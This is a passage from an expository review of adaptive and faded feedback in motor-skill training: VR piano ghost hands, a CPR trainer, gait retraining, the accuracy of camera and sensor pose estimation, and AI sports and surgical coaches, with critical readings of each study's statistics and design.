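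In *Skill-Adaptive Ghost Instructors*, Hsieh, Visser and colleagues (2026) taught people short piano melodies in virtual reality. The learner wears a headset and plays a virtual keyboard lined up with a real desk by touching the desktop. A semi-transparent grey hand, the "ghost", plays the melody in the same place as her own hand so she can copy its fingering. In one mode the ghost stays at 50% opacity, and in the other its opacity depends on how well she is playing.

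The software gives her playing three scores between 0 and 1. The pitch score is 1 if she presses the right key within 120 milliseconds of the right moment, and otherwise 0. The timing score is 1 at exactly the right moment and falls steadily to 0 at 120 milliseconds early or late. The fingering score is 1 for the intended finger, 0.5 for a finger next to it and 0 for any other. The overall score gives most of the weight to pitch:

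score = 0.7 × pitch + 0.2 × timing + 0.1 × fingering

The error is 1 minus this score. If the ghost followed the error directly it would flicker, so the software smooths it:

new smoothed error = *r* × current error + (1 − *r*) × old smoothed error

The rate *r* is larger when the current error is below the smoothed error than when it is above. The ghost therefore fades quickly when she improves and comes back slowly after a slip, which gives her a chance to correct herself first. The last step turns the smoothed error into opacity:

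opacity = 0.08 + 0.72 × smoothed error

This keeps the ghost between 8% and 80% opaque.

Hsieh and colleagues don't give the two values of *r*, so suppose it is 0.3 when she improves and 0.1 when she gets worse. Suppose also that the software updates once per note, although the real software updates every frame. Her smoothed error starts at 0.40.

| What she plays | Error | Smoothed error | Opacity |
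|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.40 | 37% |
| Right key, 60 ms late, neighbouring finger | 0.15 | 0.33 | 31% |
| Wrong key, on time, intended finger | 0.70 | 0.36 | 34% |

The wrong key is a much bigger error than any before it, but the ghost hardly brightens. If *r* were 0.3 in both directions, the ghost would return to nearly 40%.

With these weights, a learner who plays every note correctly and on time, but always with badly wrong fingers, has an error of only 0.1. The ghost then settles at about 15% opacity, even though fingering is what a demonstrating hand can teach best.

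### What the piano study found

Thirty adults, half of them with some piano experience, learned one 12-second melody in each mode, with the right hand only. The researchers varied which mode came first and which melody went with each mode. People played each half of the melody ten times and then the whole melody ten times, which took about ten minutes. They took a test without the ghost right after practice, and another after ten minutes of Sudoku, which was meant to stop them rehearsing. The table shows average accuracy on these tests.

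| | Constant ghost, straight away | Constant ghost, 10 minutes later | Adaptive ghost, straight away | Adaptive ghost, 10 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingering | 88.2% | 76.7% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Pitch | 96.8% | 87.8% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Timing | 55.0% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 46.8% |

Across both tests combined, people were significantly better at fingering (p < 0.01) and pitch (p = 0.03) after practising with the adaptive ghost. Timing did not differ significantly. The 20-percentage-point gap in fingering is large, and differences in talent between groups can't explain it because everyone practised in both modes.

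Part of the gap in pitch may come from one mistake. Hsieh and colleagues report that three people who practised with the constant ghost played the melody an octave too high in the later test. Three people in thirty scoring nothing for pitch would lower the average by ten points, and it fell by nine. These players forgot where to put their hand rather than how to play the tune. The mistake may also be easier to make on a desktop, which has no physical keys to feel. Whether it lowered their fingering scores too depends on how the software matched fingers to notes.

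The constant ghost didn't bring the temporary advantage that the guidance hypothesis predicts. People did almost equally well in practice with both ghosts, and slightly better with the adaptive one. Another possible explanation for why they learned more with the adaptive ghost is that a half-opaque hand gets in the way. The researchers capped the adaptive ghost's opacity partly to keep the keyboard visible, and a faint ghost would have given people a clearer view of the keys and their own fingers. If so, a ghost that stayed faint throughout might have worked just as well.

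The comparison can't separate these possibilities because the adaptive ghost differed from the constant one in several ways. It was usually fainter when people played well, but it was brighter when an error above 0.58 pushed it past 50%. A yoked control, in which each person's ghost followed a partner's schedule, would show whether people benefited from the tailoring or just from seeing less of the ghost.

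Hsieh and colleagues also report that people who practiced first with the adaptive ghost did better at the start of their second melody than those who practiced first with the constant one (p = 0.05). They call this transfer, but they measured it in the first two rounds of practice, with a ghost in view, so it isn't a transfer test in the sense used here.

The biggest limitation is the ten-minute delay. Schmidt and Shapiro's slide experiments produced different results after ten minutes and after two days, so the adaptive ghost's advantage might grow, shrink or disappear overnight.

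### A resuscitation trainer that fades on a timetable

In *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a trainer for chest compressions and tested learners after a 30-day wait. Chest compressions are the part of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in which the rescuer pushes down repeatedly on the patient's chest, 5 to 6 cm deep and 100 to 120 times a minute. The learner wears a headset that displays a ring on the chest of a training manikin. The ring turns blue if she presses too shallowly, green if the depth is right and red if she presses too deeply, and a wave pattern around it shows her speed. A compressed-air cylinder inside the manikin can also make the chest easier or harder to push, and can pulse upwards at 110 beats a minute when her rhythm drifts.

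Training has three rounds, each with less help than the last. In the first, the ring is always visible and the air cylinder works at full strength. In the second, the ring appears only when the trainee's average depth or speed drifts well off target, and the forces are weaker. In the third, there is no ring, only text that flashes when she makes an error and a single pulse of air when errors build up.

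Dong and colleagues call this "stage-adaptive", but the stages depend on the round number, not the learner's skill. Someone who is still pressing too shallowly at the end of the first round gets weaker help in the next. Within each round, the help does respond to errors, much like bandwidth feedback.

The 60 participants, mostly medical students with no systematic CPR training, trained in five randomly assigned groups of 12. Four groups got the same help in every round, seeing their results on either a television or the manikin's chest and practising with or without the forces. The fifth group had the chest display and the forces, both of which faded. Every test and practice round had 150 compressions, and everyone returned for the test a month later. The table compares the share of compressions at the right depth in the fading group and in the group that had the same help at constant strength.

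| | Constant help | Fading help |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| Practice round 1 | 67.8% | 60.1% |
| Practice round 2 | 80.0% | 67.7% |
| Practice round 3 | 88.4% | 75.0% |
| Just after training, no help | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| 30 days later, no help | 73.0% | 74.8% |

The group with constant help did better during practice and just afterwards, but the fading group did better a month later, as the guidance hypothesis predicts. The results for speed followed the same pattern, with the fading group 1.8 points ahead after 30 days. Three-quarters of the fading group told interviewers they had come to rely more on bodily sensations.

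### How much can the 30-day difference bear?

A lead of 1.8 percentage points is about three compressions in 150. Dong and colleagues report it as highly significant (p < 0.001), but there are three reasons to doubt that.

In the first round, when both groups were supposed to get full help, the constant group got 67.8% of compressions right and the fading group 60.1%. That gap is more than four times as large as the one a month later. Either it arose by chance, or the groups were treated differently in that round and the study compared something other than the schedules it describes.

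The statistical test also adjusts each person's 30-day score for their score just after training, when the constant group was ahead, so in effect it compares how much skill each group lost. The fading group did lose less, falling by 3.7 points compared with 8.8 for the constant group, but partly because its score after training was lower. A trainer wants to know who is better at CPR a month later, and for that it would be more sensible to adjust for skill before training.

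The reported figures are also hard to believe. The paper gives no standard deviations, but its test of the scores just after training implies a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points within each group. If every learner had the same skill and an 80% chance of getting each compression right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.3 points over 150 compressions. Real learners also differ in skill, and their errors tend to come in runs, which should spread the scores further. Either the accuracy score isn't simply the percentage of compressions done correctly, or something is wrong with the analysis.

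If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, which wouldn't be surprising in novices, the 95% confidence interval for the 30-day difference would run from about −7 to +10 points. By the power formula used earlier for the laboratory experiments, a study with 12 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

The study suggests that fading did no serious harm. The fading group got less help for two of its three rounds but finished the month at about the same level as the group with constant help. The kind of help may matter more than the schedule. The group that practised with the television and no forces got 49.7% of compressions right after 30 days, 23 percentage points below the group with constant help from the chest display and the forces.

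Dong and colleagues point out that fading guidance only suits training. A device that helps a rescuer during a real cardiac arrest should give all the help it can, because the rescuer will have it throughout.

### Robots that help only when needed

The air cylinder in the manikin works much like a rehabilitation robot that assists "as needed". A robot that always moves a patient's arm along the correct path prevents errors, but Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite found that frequent physical guidance of this kind left people with the worst retention. An assist-as-needed robot pushes the arm only when it strays too far from the path, so the patient has to make the movement herself.

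In the CPR trainer, the manikin's chest normally resists with a force of 100 newtons. When the learner's average depth over her last five compressions leaves the 5 to 6 cm range, the controller changes the resistance:

resistance = 100 + *K* × (average depth − 5.5 cm)

The controller keeps the result within safe limits. The paper doesn't give *K*, but if it were 20 newtons per centimetre, the chest would soften to 80 newtons for a learner averaging 4.5 cm. Once her average is back in range, the resistance returns to 100 newtons, closing a tenth of the remaining gap at each update.

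This lets a novice feel what the right depth is like, and one participant reported remembering the feeling. The risk is that a novice learns to reach 5.5 cm with less force than a real chest requires, but the results don't suggest that this happened on the manikin. Among the groups with constant help, those that had the forces outscored those that didn't after 30 days, by 13 points with the television and 19 with the chest display. The comparison with Winstein and colleagues' result isn't exact, but here the learner still had to push.

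The share of the movement that the guidance takes over does seem to matter. Hsieh and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Kodama and colleagues in which some learners followed a ghost and others shared control of one virtual body with a teacher. Both groups learned faster than people without guidance. When the guidance stopped, performance fell most in the shared-control group and least in the group that had never had guidance. As with the golfer's phone, a bigger drop doesn't by itself show dependence. Hsieh and colleagues also cite a 2013 tennis study by Marchal-Crespo and colleagues as a source for the concern that physical guidance can make learners passive.

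Some direct tests of faded guidance have used rowing simulators. In *Sensor-based augmented visual feedback for coordination training in healthy adults*, Hegi, Heitz and Kredel (2023) reviewed 26 studies of visual feedback on complex movements, including four that used the same simulator. In three of the four, the help depended on the rower's errors. Sigrist and colleagues' simulator showed a model oar that became more transparent as errors shrank, as the piano ghost does. In an experiment by Rauter and colleagues with 40 people in five groups, retention did not differ significantly between visual feedback and physical guidance.

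Another of Rauter and colleagues' experiments included the yoked control that the piano study lacked. The system gave rowers either visual feedback on the oar's path or sound feedback on its speed, depending on which error was larger. The researchers found no significant difference between these rowers and their yoked partners on the later test, but with 16 people in total, the experiment could have detected only a very large benefit from tailoring.

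### Retraining runners

Clinicians have used faded feedback for years to teach runners to land more softly. A hard landing sends a shock up the shin. Some studies have linked this shock to stress fractures, but others found no clear difference between injured and uninjured runners. *Gait retraining* (Davis, 2011) describes showing runners live feedback and then slowly removing it, so that they learn to rely on their own internal cues.

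*Effects of two gait retraining programs*, a trial with runners who had knee pain, gives a typical schedule. Runners in the programme that used shin-shock feedback ran four times a week for two weeks, building up from 15 to 30 minutes. In supervised sessions they watched a live graph from a sensor taped to the shin and tried to keep its peaks below a line set at about half their usual shock. Over the last four sessions, the feedback was gradually withdrawn on a fixed timetable, like the CPR trainer's.

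Runners seem to keep the new habit for at least a few weeks. In *Gait retraining to reduce lower extremity loading in runners*, Crowell and Davis (2011) trained ten runners whose peak shin acceleration, or shock, was more than eight times the acceleration of gravity. *Non-Standardized Methods of Assessing Tibial Loads During Different Gait Speeds*, a review, describes a study of experienced runners in which peak shock was 48% lower straight after training and 44% lower a month later. In another, by Clansey and colleagues, the reduction was 31% after training and 22% a month later. In *Field-Based Gait Retraining to Reduce Impact Loading Using Tibial Accelerometers*, a feasibility study of outdoor training, all but one runner kept the reduction for a month. Its recommendations for future trials include at least eight sessions with faded feedback and a target no more than 20% below the runner's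 usual shock.

The largest trial, *Gait retraining for the reduction of injury occurrence in novice distance runners* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), measured injuries. One group had eight sessions over two weeks with a live display of landing force that gradually faded, while a control group ran on the treadmill without the display. Over the following year, the retrained runners had a 62% lower risk of injury, according to *Music-based biofeedback to reduce tibial shock in over-ground running*.

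That is an impressive result for two weeks' training, but it is weak evidence about fading. Hegi and colleagues point out that the control group wasn't told to run more softly. The benefit could therefore have come from the instruction, the display or the fading schedule. The physiotherapy database PEDro rates Chan and colleagues' trial 6 out of 10 for quality, noting that nobody was blinded and that follow-up was inadequate. OrthoEvidence, a service that reviews orthopaedic research, reports that 390 runners were randomised, while Hegi and colleagues count 320. If the other 70 dropped out, the trial lost about 18% of its runners.

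None of these running studies compared faded with constant feedback. Only two of the 26 studies that Hegi and colleagues reviewed used fading. Chan and colleagues' trial compared it with no feedback, and a study by Teng and colleagues, which taught 12 runners to lean further forward, had no comparison group. *Gait Retraining for Patellofemoral Pain in Runners*, a review of reviews, describes a 2022 review that recommends faded feedback for runners but calls for stronger randomised trials. Fading is a reasonable choice, since runners eventually have to manage without the display, but these studies can't show that it teaches them more than constant feedback does.

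### Help that was never tested by removing it

Hegi and colleagues sorted their studies by whether people were tested with the feedback on or after it was removed. In every comparison made with the feedback on, people who received it did better on at least one measure than people who didn't. After the feedback was removed, benefits and null results were about equally common. This would fit with feedback often giving a temporary lift, but the two sets of studies covered different tasks, and the reviewers did not test the difference statistically. They judged most of the 26 studies of lasting effects to be at high risk of bias, and 18 had fewer than 15 people per group, so they didn't pool the results.

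A newer study of adaptive help leaves the main question open. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (November 2026), Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues used an overhead camera to follow people as they assembled and disassembled a pneumatic piston. With full guidance, a screen highlighted the next part and where it should go, and showed written steps and a looping video of an expert. The middle level gave only a table of steps and results, and the lowest gave little more than the name of the current step.

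Eight employees of the research institute, none with assembly experience, completed 70 trials in total. They moved most smoothly with full guidance and least smoothly with the lowest level of guidance. The researchers found no difference in completion time or in the number of failed steps. Despite the title, the system didn't adapt to anyone. The researchers shuffled the order of the guidance levels across trials, so each person's skill carried over from one level to the next.

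Delphin and colleagues mention the guidance hypothesis as a reason for comparing the levels, but they did not test anyone after the guidance ended, and they say their results neither confirm nor refute it. Smoother movement with full guidance could mean people were learning the task well or just following the screen closely. Five of the eight thought the middle level would be best for learning, and only one would have chosen full guidance for daily use.

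## What can a sensor-based coach diagnose, and what if it is wrong?

A coach that fades its feedback perfectly can still do harm if the feedback is wrong. Suppose the golfer films her putts with her phone, and after a miss she hears "keep your left wrist still". To produce that cue, the software estimated her joint positions from the video, compared them with a model of a good stroke, identified the wrist as the cause of the miss and put that conclusion into words. A mistake at any of these steps ends up in the advice, and the golfer hears only the advice, without the steps behind it.

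Cameras and worn sensors can measure many slow movements to within several degrees, but they are less accurate for some fast ones. From position data alone, a coach often can't determine how hard the muscles were working, whether a difference from the model movement matters, or what caused it. Learners may follow wrong advice even when they could have seen the right answer themselves.

### Measuring the body

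A video frame is flat, so pose-estimation software, which locates a person's joints in video, has to infer how far each joint is from the camera. *Validating Single-Camera Pose Estimation Against Multi-Camera Motion Capture for Accessible Biomechanical Assessment* (Pratapneni, Halvorson and colleagues, 2026) compared one iPhone with an eight-camera laboratory system while 51 adults walked on a treadmill, stood up from a chair and bent forwards and backwards. The iPhone's measurements differed from the laboratory system's by 5.95 cm for joint positions and by 2° to 11° for joint angles, depending on the joint. These are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight.

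Only about a fifth of the squared position error lay in the plane facing the camera, and the rest lay in directions that depend on judging depth. *Monocular Markerless Motion Capture Enables Quantitative Assessment of Upper Extremity Reachable Workspace* (2026) found a similar pattern in healthy adults reaching for targets all around them. A single camera in front was about as accurate as a laboratory system for reaches in front of the body, and its errors were mostly in reaches behind or across the body.

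Accuracy at home may be worse than these figures. Pratapneni and colleagues rotated and rescaled each phone recording to fit the laboratory one before comparing them, which removed some of the error a user would face. The movements they tested were also slow compared with a golf swing.

Worn sensors avoid the depth problem, but their angle measurements can drift. Their gyroscopes measure how fast a limb is turning, and the software adds up those speeds to get an angle, so an error of 0.1° per second would grow to 6° in a minute. *Motion Capture Technologies for Athletic Performance Enhancement and Injury Risk Assessment* describes this drift as a limit of worn sensors during long recordings, although software that also uses gravity and the Earth's magnetic field can reduce it.

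*A Simple Minimum-Setup Pipeline for Using Leg-Worn Inertial Sensors* reports that sensor readings of knee bend differed from laboratory readings by less than 5° in walking, 5° to 6° in other slow movements and 5.4° to 9.4° in fast sports movements. *Validation of a Commercially Available IMU-Based System Against an Optoelectronic System* reports errors below 4.5° when people moved one leg or trunk joint at a time, and up to 7.1° in squats.

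The table compares worn sensors with video. The walking figures come from *Measuring Lower-Limb Kinematics in Walking*, which used smartphone cameras. The jumping figures come from a 2025 study of 30 people by Bertozzi, as listed in the review *IMU- and Vision-Based Measurement Techniques for Joint Kinematics*.

| Movement and angle | Error, worn sensors | Error, video |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, knee bend | 5.7° | 7.4° |
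| Walking, sideways hip angle | 6.1° | 4.1° |
| Jumping and landing, knee bend | 6.1–6.5° | 6.9–7.8° |
| Jumping and landing, hip bend | 13.8–15.6° | 21.6–23.7° |

Neither method is better for every joint, and an error that is harmless for one purpose can make a measurement useless for another. *Motion Analysis Technologies for ACL Injury Prevention*, which covers screening athletes for the risk of knee-ligament injury, considers a 6° error when the limit for inward knee tilt is 10°. A knee tilting 5° could read as 11° and set off a warning, while one tilting 15° could read as 9° and pass.

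Part of a sensor's error is constant across attempts, and part of it varies. Pratapneni and colleagues found that most of the phone's error was constant. Constant error matters less for tracking progress. If the phone always reads the golfer's knees as 8° too straight, it can still show that she bends them 5° more than last week. But if it compares her knees with a textbook figure, the comparison will be off by the full 8°.

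### Comparing the movement with a model

Many coaches get their model of a good movement from an expert. *AgentCoach* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds its model from an online tutorial video. A language model lists the tutor's coaching points, such as "aim for a 90-degree knee bend", and matches each one to something that software can measure, such as a joint angle or the distance between the feet. The system measures these in one repetition by the tutor and in each of the learner's attempts. It marks a fault when an angle differs from the tutor's by more than 15° or a distance by more than 10%.

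Ma and colleagues tested the two language-model steps against lists of coaching points that two researchers had checked. About 85% of the points the system listed were on the checked lists. When given the checked points, the system matched 94% of them to the right measurements. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, about 80% of the system's checks are both genuine coaching points and correctly measured. This is respectable for an automatic process, but the same language model also judged which points counted as matches.

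The comparison then includes errors from two measurements. Suppose the software's error on each angle is random, with a standard deviation of 8°, and a learner matches the tutor exactly. If the tutor's angle were known perfectly, the system would still mark a fault on about 6% of attempts. With the same error in the tutor's angle, the standard deviation of the difference rises to 11.3°, and false faults rise to about 18% of attempts on average. The tutor's error is more harmful because the software measures the tutor only once, so the same error stays in the target for every attempt the learner makes.

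A wider threshold can allow for sensor error, but it also misses real faults. Ma and colleagues used a fixed threshold and acknowledge that human coaches adjust theirs. A yoga teacher accepts looser positions from older people and beginners, while a table-tennis coach demands a more precise racket angle as a player improves.

### Forces that a camera can't see

Ma and colleagues collected coaching points from 55 tutorial videos but had to drop those that nobody could check from posture alone, such as points about muscle use ("engage your core"), breathing, where the learner's weight should be, and the angle of a racket. AgentCoach therefore can't comment on these things, even though tutors do.

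The reason is that a joint's movement depends on the net torque, or turning force, acting on it. If the muscles that bend an elbow produce 5 newton-metres and those that straighten it produce 3, the net torque is 2 newton-metres. It is also 2 if they produce 20 and 18. The two arms move identically on video, but the second is braced and will tire sooner. A coach therefore can't tell from joint angles whether the learner needs to relax. Similarly, the golfer's hands look much the same whether she holds the putter lightly or tightly.

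Measuring force directly takes a sensor at the point of contact. Huard, Nargund and Sra (2026), in *Externalizing Hand Grip Pressure Through Real-Time Visual Feedback*, put 20 pressure sensors in a glove and asked 28 novices to match the grips of baseball and table-tennis experts while watching a live display. In a pilot study, people couldn't use 20 separate readings at once, so the researchers grouped the sensors into four regions of the hand. They then compared two displays, a picture of the hand with smoothly varying colours and numbered bars. People judged the bars to be more precise but matched the expert's pressure more accurately with the colours.

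Tian, Li and colleagues used a more detailed glove in *High-resolution tactile observation makes hidden racket-control mechanisms learnable* (October 2026). It has 864 contact sensors and takes 100 readings a second. They recorded 7,736 badminton strokes by 50 players, from beginners to members of a national team, and used the readings to work out which parts of the hand press together and in what order.

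They also repeated this analysis with less data. It recovered 57% of the boundaries between regions of the hand with half the sensors, and 12% with 108 sensors. It kept 93–95% of the timing relationships between regions at 50 readings a second, 55–64% at 30, and 10–19% at 20. Ordinary webcams, including the one AgentCoach used, record 30 frames a second. Experts redistributed the force across their hands an average of 8.6 milliseconds after hitting the shuttlecock, compared with 19.0 milliseconds for the least skilled group. That difference is less than a third of the time between webcam frames.

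These percentages measure agreement with the full glove's results, so they show how much detail is lost, not whether the loss would matter to a learner. Even the full glove doesn't measure the sideways forces that come with friction, only how hard the hand presses into the handle.

### Different movements, same result

A difference from an expert isn't necessarily a fault. As a simplification, suppose the angle of the golfer's putter face at impact is her forearm rotation plus her wrist rotation. An expert has zero rotation at both. The golfer's forearms are 3° open and her wrists 3° closed, so her putter face is also square to the target. A coach that compares each joint with the expert's would report two faults, even though her stroke sends the ball straight.

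Advice that fixes only one of them makes her worse. If she follows the phone's advice and keeps her wrists still, the face arrives 3° open. On a three-metre putt, a ball that starts where the face points will pass about 16 cm to the side of the hole. She would have to change both parts together, and the only gain would be a stroke more like the expert's.

The right form also depends on a person's proportions. Someone with long thighs has to lean further forward in a squat to stay balanced, so copying the trunk angle of a tutor with short thighs could tip her backwards. In follow-up interviews, AgentCoach's users said that human coaches adjust their expectations to a person's body and level, whereas the system does not.

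Learners may not move steadily closer to the expert pattern as they improve. In Tian and colleagues' badminton data, the hands of the least skilled players worked in 16 regions, those of advanced players in 20 and those of experts in 17, so by this count the least skilled players were closer to the experts than the advanced players were. Advanced players also used the longest sequences of regions. A coach that scored learners by their distance from the expert pattern could therefore give an improving player a lower score.

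This evidence is tentative because the researchers compared different people at each skill level instead of following the same people from beginner to expert. The pattern also largely disappeared when they divided the hand by anatomy instead of letting the software find the regions. Still, the possibility is a reason to check the result of a movement before correcting its form. If a golfer's putts go in, odd-looking wrists may not need correcting.

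### Faults that start earlier

Suppose the putter face really is open at impact and the ball misses to the right. The golfer may have turned her wrists late, gripped the club badly or aimed her shoulders to the right before the stroke. The phone can measure the open face more easily than any of these causes, so it may tell her to close the face with her wrists. If her shoulders were the cause, she'll have learned a second fault that cancels the first, which she'll have to unlearn if she ever fixes her aim.

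The coaches whom Ma and colleagues interviewed deal with this by correcting the early steps of a movement before the later ones, and they usually mention one thing per attempt. Software can follow the same rule, but the earliest difference a camera detects may not be the cause of the later ones. It may be a harmless habit, and the real cause may be something the camera can't detect, such as grip pressure.

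Data from ordinary practice can't easily settle the question either. To work out the order of events in the hand, Tian and colleagues measured how well activity in one region predicted activity in another a few hundredths of a second later. Such a prediction doesn't show that one region's activity caused the other's, because a third event, such as a turn of the wrist, could cause both at different delays.

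In *ViSTAR*, Lee, Saiki and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem with a basketball coach that uses an augmented-reality headset. They had no recordings that paired correct and faulty versions of the same move, so they created faulty versions by altering individual joints in the data. Software trained on such examples can learn which joint differs most, but it may not learn how a real fault in the feet affects the hands.

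The straightforward way to find a cause is to change one thing and see what happens, as human teachers do all the time. The phone could prompt the golfer to take ten putts with her shoulders lined up along a club on the floor. If the putter face is no longer open at impact, her aim was the problem, and she doesn't need to change what her wrists do.

### What the badminton players gained

Tian and colleagues tested whether feedback based on their measurements could help people learn. They randomly assigned 24 beginner, intermediate and advanced learners to two groups of 12. One group received only the system's estimate of their level, and the other also received corrections. The system compared each learner's hand forces with an average expert pattern and identified the three largest differences in where the hand pressed and the three largest in when it pressed. It also suggested changes to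 the path of the hand.

Everyone practised for ten minutes, dividing the time among five strokes as they liked. Three experts then scored shuffled clips from before and after practice on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which group a player was in. Learners who were told what to change gained 0.72 levels, and those told only their level gained 0.05. All 12 people in the first group improved. In the other group, five improved, six stayed the same and one got worse.

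The paper's test statistics imply a Hedges' g of about 1.6 for this difference, far larger than most effects of feedback schedules. Small experiments tend to overestimate effects, and the comparison group received little useful feedback, since being told "you are at level 2" gives a player nothing to try. The experts didn't always agree. A single expert's scores had a reliability of only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although averaging three experts' scores raised this to 0.74.

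The trial shows that specific corrections beat a grade alone over ten minutes. It is weaker evidence that the glove's diagnoses were right, because any concrete advice might have focused people's practice. A yoked control, in which some learners get corrections the glove produced for someone else, could test this. The hand measurements are also inconclusive, because although the guided players' main effort came about 15 milliseconds earlier after practice, as the experts' did, the estimated effect of the guidance was too uncertain to show whether it made the timing earlier or later.

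Six of the guided learners came back for two more sessions, a day apart. On average, they gained 0.63 levels per session and lost about half of that (0.33) before the next one, finishing 1.23 levels above where they began. The clips filmed at the start of a session are the closest thing here to a retention test, provided that the players made those strokes without the system's guidance. The researchers followed nobody from the other group, so the drop isn't evidence of dependence.

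### Putting the measurements into words

Language models have made the last step, writing the cue, much easier. After each attempt, AgentCoach turns its list of faults into a spoken sentence or two, taking the learner's last five attempts into account. It corrects a new fault, explains one that keeps returning, praises a recovery and stays silent when all is going well.

Ma and colleagues tested the coach with 24 adults. Each person practised three skills ten times each, with a different kind of feedback for each skill. The first kind highlighted faulty limbs on a screen, the second added a spoken list of differences from the tutor, and the third was the full coach. Participants initially passed 83–86% of the coaching points. By the tenth attempt, they passed at least 95% with the full coach, about 93% with the spoken list and under 89% with the highlights.

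The study scored learners only while the feedback was on, and the system that gave the advice also did the scoring. If the camera misread a learner's elbow and she adjusted her arm until the system stopped correcting her, her score would have improved while her movement got worse. An outside judge, like the badminton experts, would have caught this.

The wording also affected how much the feedback raised people's confidence in doing the movement correctly, which they rated 3.2 out of 5 with the spoken list and 4.0 with the full coach. Both relied on the same kind of camera measurements. The coach could detect no more than the list could, but it was more convincing because it told people what to do next. People rated the system's accuracy in detecting mistakes at 3.7, and the researchers noticed that loose clothing and hidden limbs interfered with the software.

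*From Dashboards to Dialogue* (2025) tested a similar idea for fast driving. Sixteen people drove laps in a simulator and reviewed them with video and data alone, or with the same tools plus a conversational coach. With the coach, people improved their lap times, average speed and steering in the short term. They also found it more useful, though it made them slightly more nervous. The researchers' summary reports no later test without the coach. The coach spoke only after each lap, so drivers at least had to drive each one unaided.

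In ViSTAR's evaluation, also with 16 people, participants generally preferred the system's written feedback to a coach's, partly because it was more concrete. Lee and colleagues say their sample is too small for strong claims about performance. Preference is poor evidence that a diagnosis is correct, because learners who need a coach probably can't judge the diagnosis themselves.

### Improving only what the AI measures

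A coach can measure accurately, give good advice on every point it checks and still lead the learner's overall skill in the wrong direction. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, looked for this problem in a neurosurgery simulator. An algorithm had examined 270 measures of how people remove a simulated brain tumour and chosen the four that best distinguished experts: bleeding rate, the weaker hand's maximum force, its maximum acceleration, and the distance between the tips of the two instruments.

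Forty-six medical students each removed five simulated tumours. After each attempt, half received feedback on the four measures, with videos of good and bad technique, and the other half received none. The coached students reached expert standards on what they were taught. Fifty-two other measures also changed significantly between the first and fifth attempts for the coached students, but not for the uncoached students.

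The coached students damaged less healthy tissue than the uncoached ones and met the expert standard on that measure. But their stronger hand, which had received very little feedback, moved more slowly than the uncoached students' did, and its speed was further from the expert range. They also removed the tumour more slowly than the uncoached students, and the difference was about a third of the experts' average rate. Only the uncoached students had got faster with practice.

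Fazlollahi and colleagues made no correction for testing 180 measures, so about nine would appear to change in a group by chance alone. Chance can't explain all 52 changes, though a few are probably false alarms. Slowing down may not have been bad, either. Experts who scored the operations without knowing the groups rated the coached students higher overall and gave them better marks for economy of movement. It may be sensible for a beginner to learn to spare healthy tissue first and to work faster later.

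The researchers would have missed these effects if they had looked only at the four chosen measures. An algorithm picks measures that separate experts from novices, but such a measure can be a by-product of expertise. Expert surgeons may keep their instruments close together because they know exactly where they are working. A student who copies the distance doesn't gain that knowledge and may slow down to keep the instruments close. Similarly, if the golfer's app graded only the angle of the putter face, she might steer the putter to keep the face square and lose her feel for how hard to hit the ball.

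### Learners who followed false results

In 1992 Buekers, Magill and Hall tested what people do when feedback contradicts their own senses. People had to time a hand movement to match a moving light's arrival at a target, and they could see whether they were early or late. One group heard its true timing error after each attempt. A second group heard results that were always wrong by 100 milliseconds, so someone who was exactly on time was told she was late. A third group got true results for 50 attempts and false ones for the last 25, and a fourth got no feedback.

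People who heard true results did no better in practice or on later tests than people who heard none, which suggests that they could already see what they needed to know. Yet people who heard false results followed them and learned to move too early. The group that switched to false results also learned to move too early, despite 50 attempts of correct experience. Both groups still did so when tested without results a day and a week later.

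McNevin, Magill and Buekers reported in 1994 that the error also carried over when the light moved faster or slower than in practice. Magill's explanation is that beginners trust the number because they are unsure how to read what they see. A gap of a tenth of a second is visible but hard to judge. Experience may not fully protect against wrong feedback either. In 2007 Ford, Hodges and Williams had skilled footballers chip a ball over a barrier without seeing its flight, then showed some of them video altered to make the ball appear to fly lower than it had. Those players began kicking higher than players who saw true video. Their mistake was more reasonable, though, because they couldn't check the video against their own view.

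The 1992 result is a reason not to comment on what a learner can already see. Accurate feedback about results added nothing, and false feedback taught people to do the task wrong, so even when a coach is rarely wrong, such comments can do harm but can't help. For example, a phone has no good reason to announce that a putt stopped short on an open green, where the golfer can see the ball.

The golfer can't see the angle of the putter face well, so correct readings could help her, but she also can't easily spot wrong ones. The false results in 1992 were off by the same amount every time, and so is much of the error in camera measurements. Suppose the phone always reads the face as 2° more open than it is, and she corrects half of each reported error. Starting from a square face, she will be 1° closed after one comment, 1.5° after two and about 1.9° after five. On a three-metre putt, 2° sends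 the ball about 10 cm to the side.

If the phone commented on every fifth putt, she would need 25 putts instead of five to develop the same fault. Less frequent feedback slows the damage without preventing it, but it also gives her more putts in which to notice that the ball keeps drifting left. This is a better argument for sparse feedback from a sensor of uncertain accuracy than the experiments on frequency provide, since they nearly always used true results. A threshold would only partly help. A 3° band would hide a constant 2° error on her good putts, but the error would still distort every reading outside the band.

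Confident language makes a wrong diagnosis worse. "Close the putter face a little" leaves out that the reading might be several degrees off, just as a chatbot can state a wrong math answer as fluently as a right one. The app could instead tell the golfer that her hands were hidden on that putt, or say nothing when its reading is unreliable. This would probably sound less impressive, and people might like the app less.

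The golfer's judgement can also help check the phone. If she guesses the face angle before hearing it, as in the experiments on estimating errors, the app can record both. She is probably wrong if the two disagree only now and then, but if they differ by about the same amount every time, either could be wrong, and the ball's starting direction can help decide which. If the phone keeps reporting an open face while a right-handed golfer's ball keeps starting left, the app should ask her to check the camera before asking her to change her stroke.

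## Do AI tutors leave learners less able to work alone?

An AI tutor can do a student's work for her, whereas a golfer with an AI coach still has to hit every putt herself. Researchers test how this affects skill by having some people practise with the AI and others without it, then having everyone work alone.

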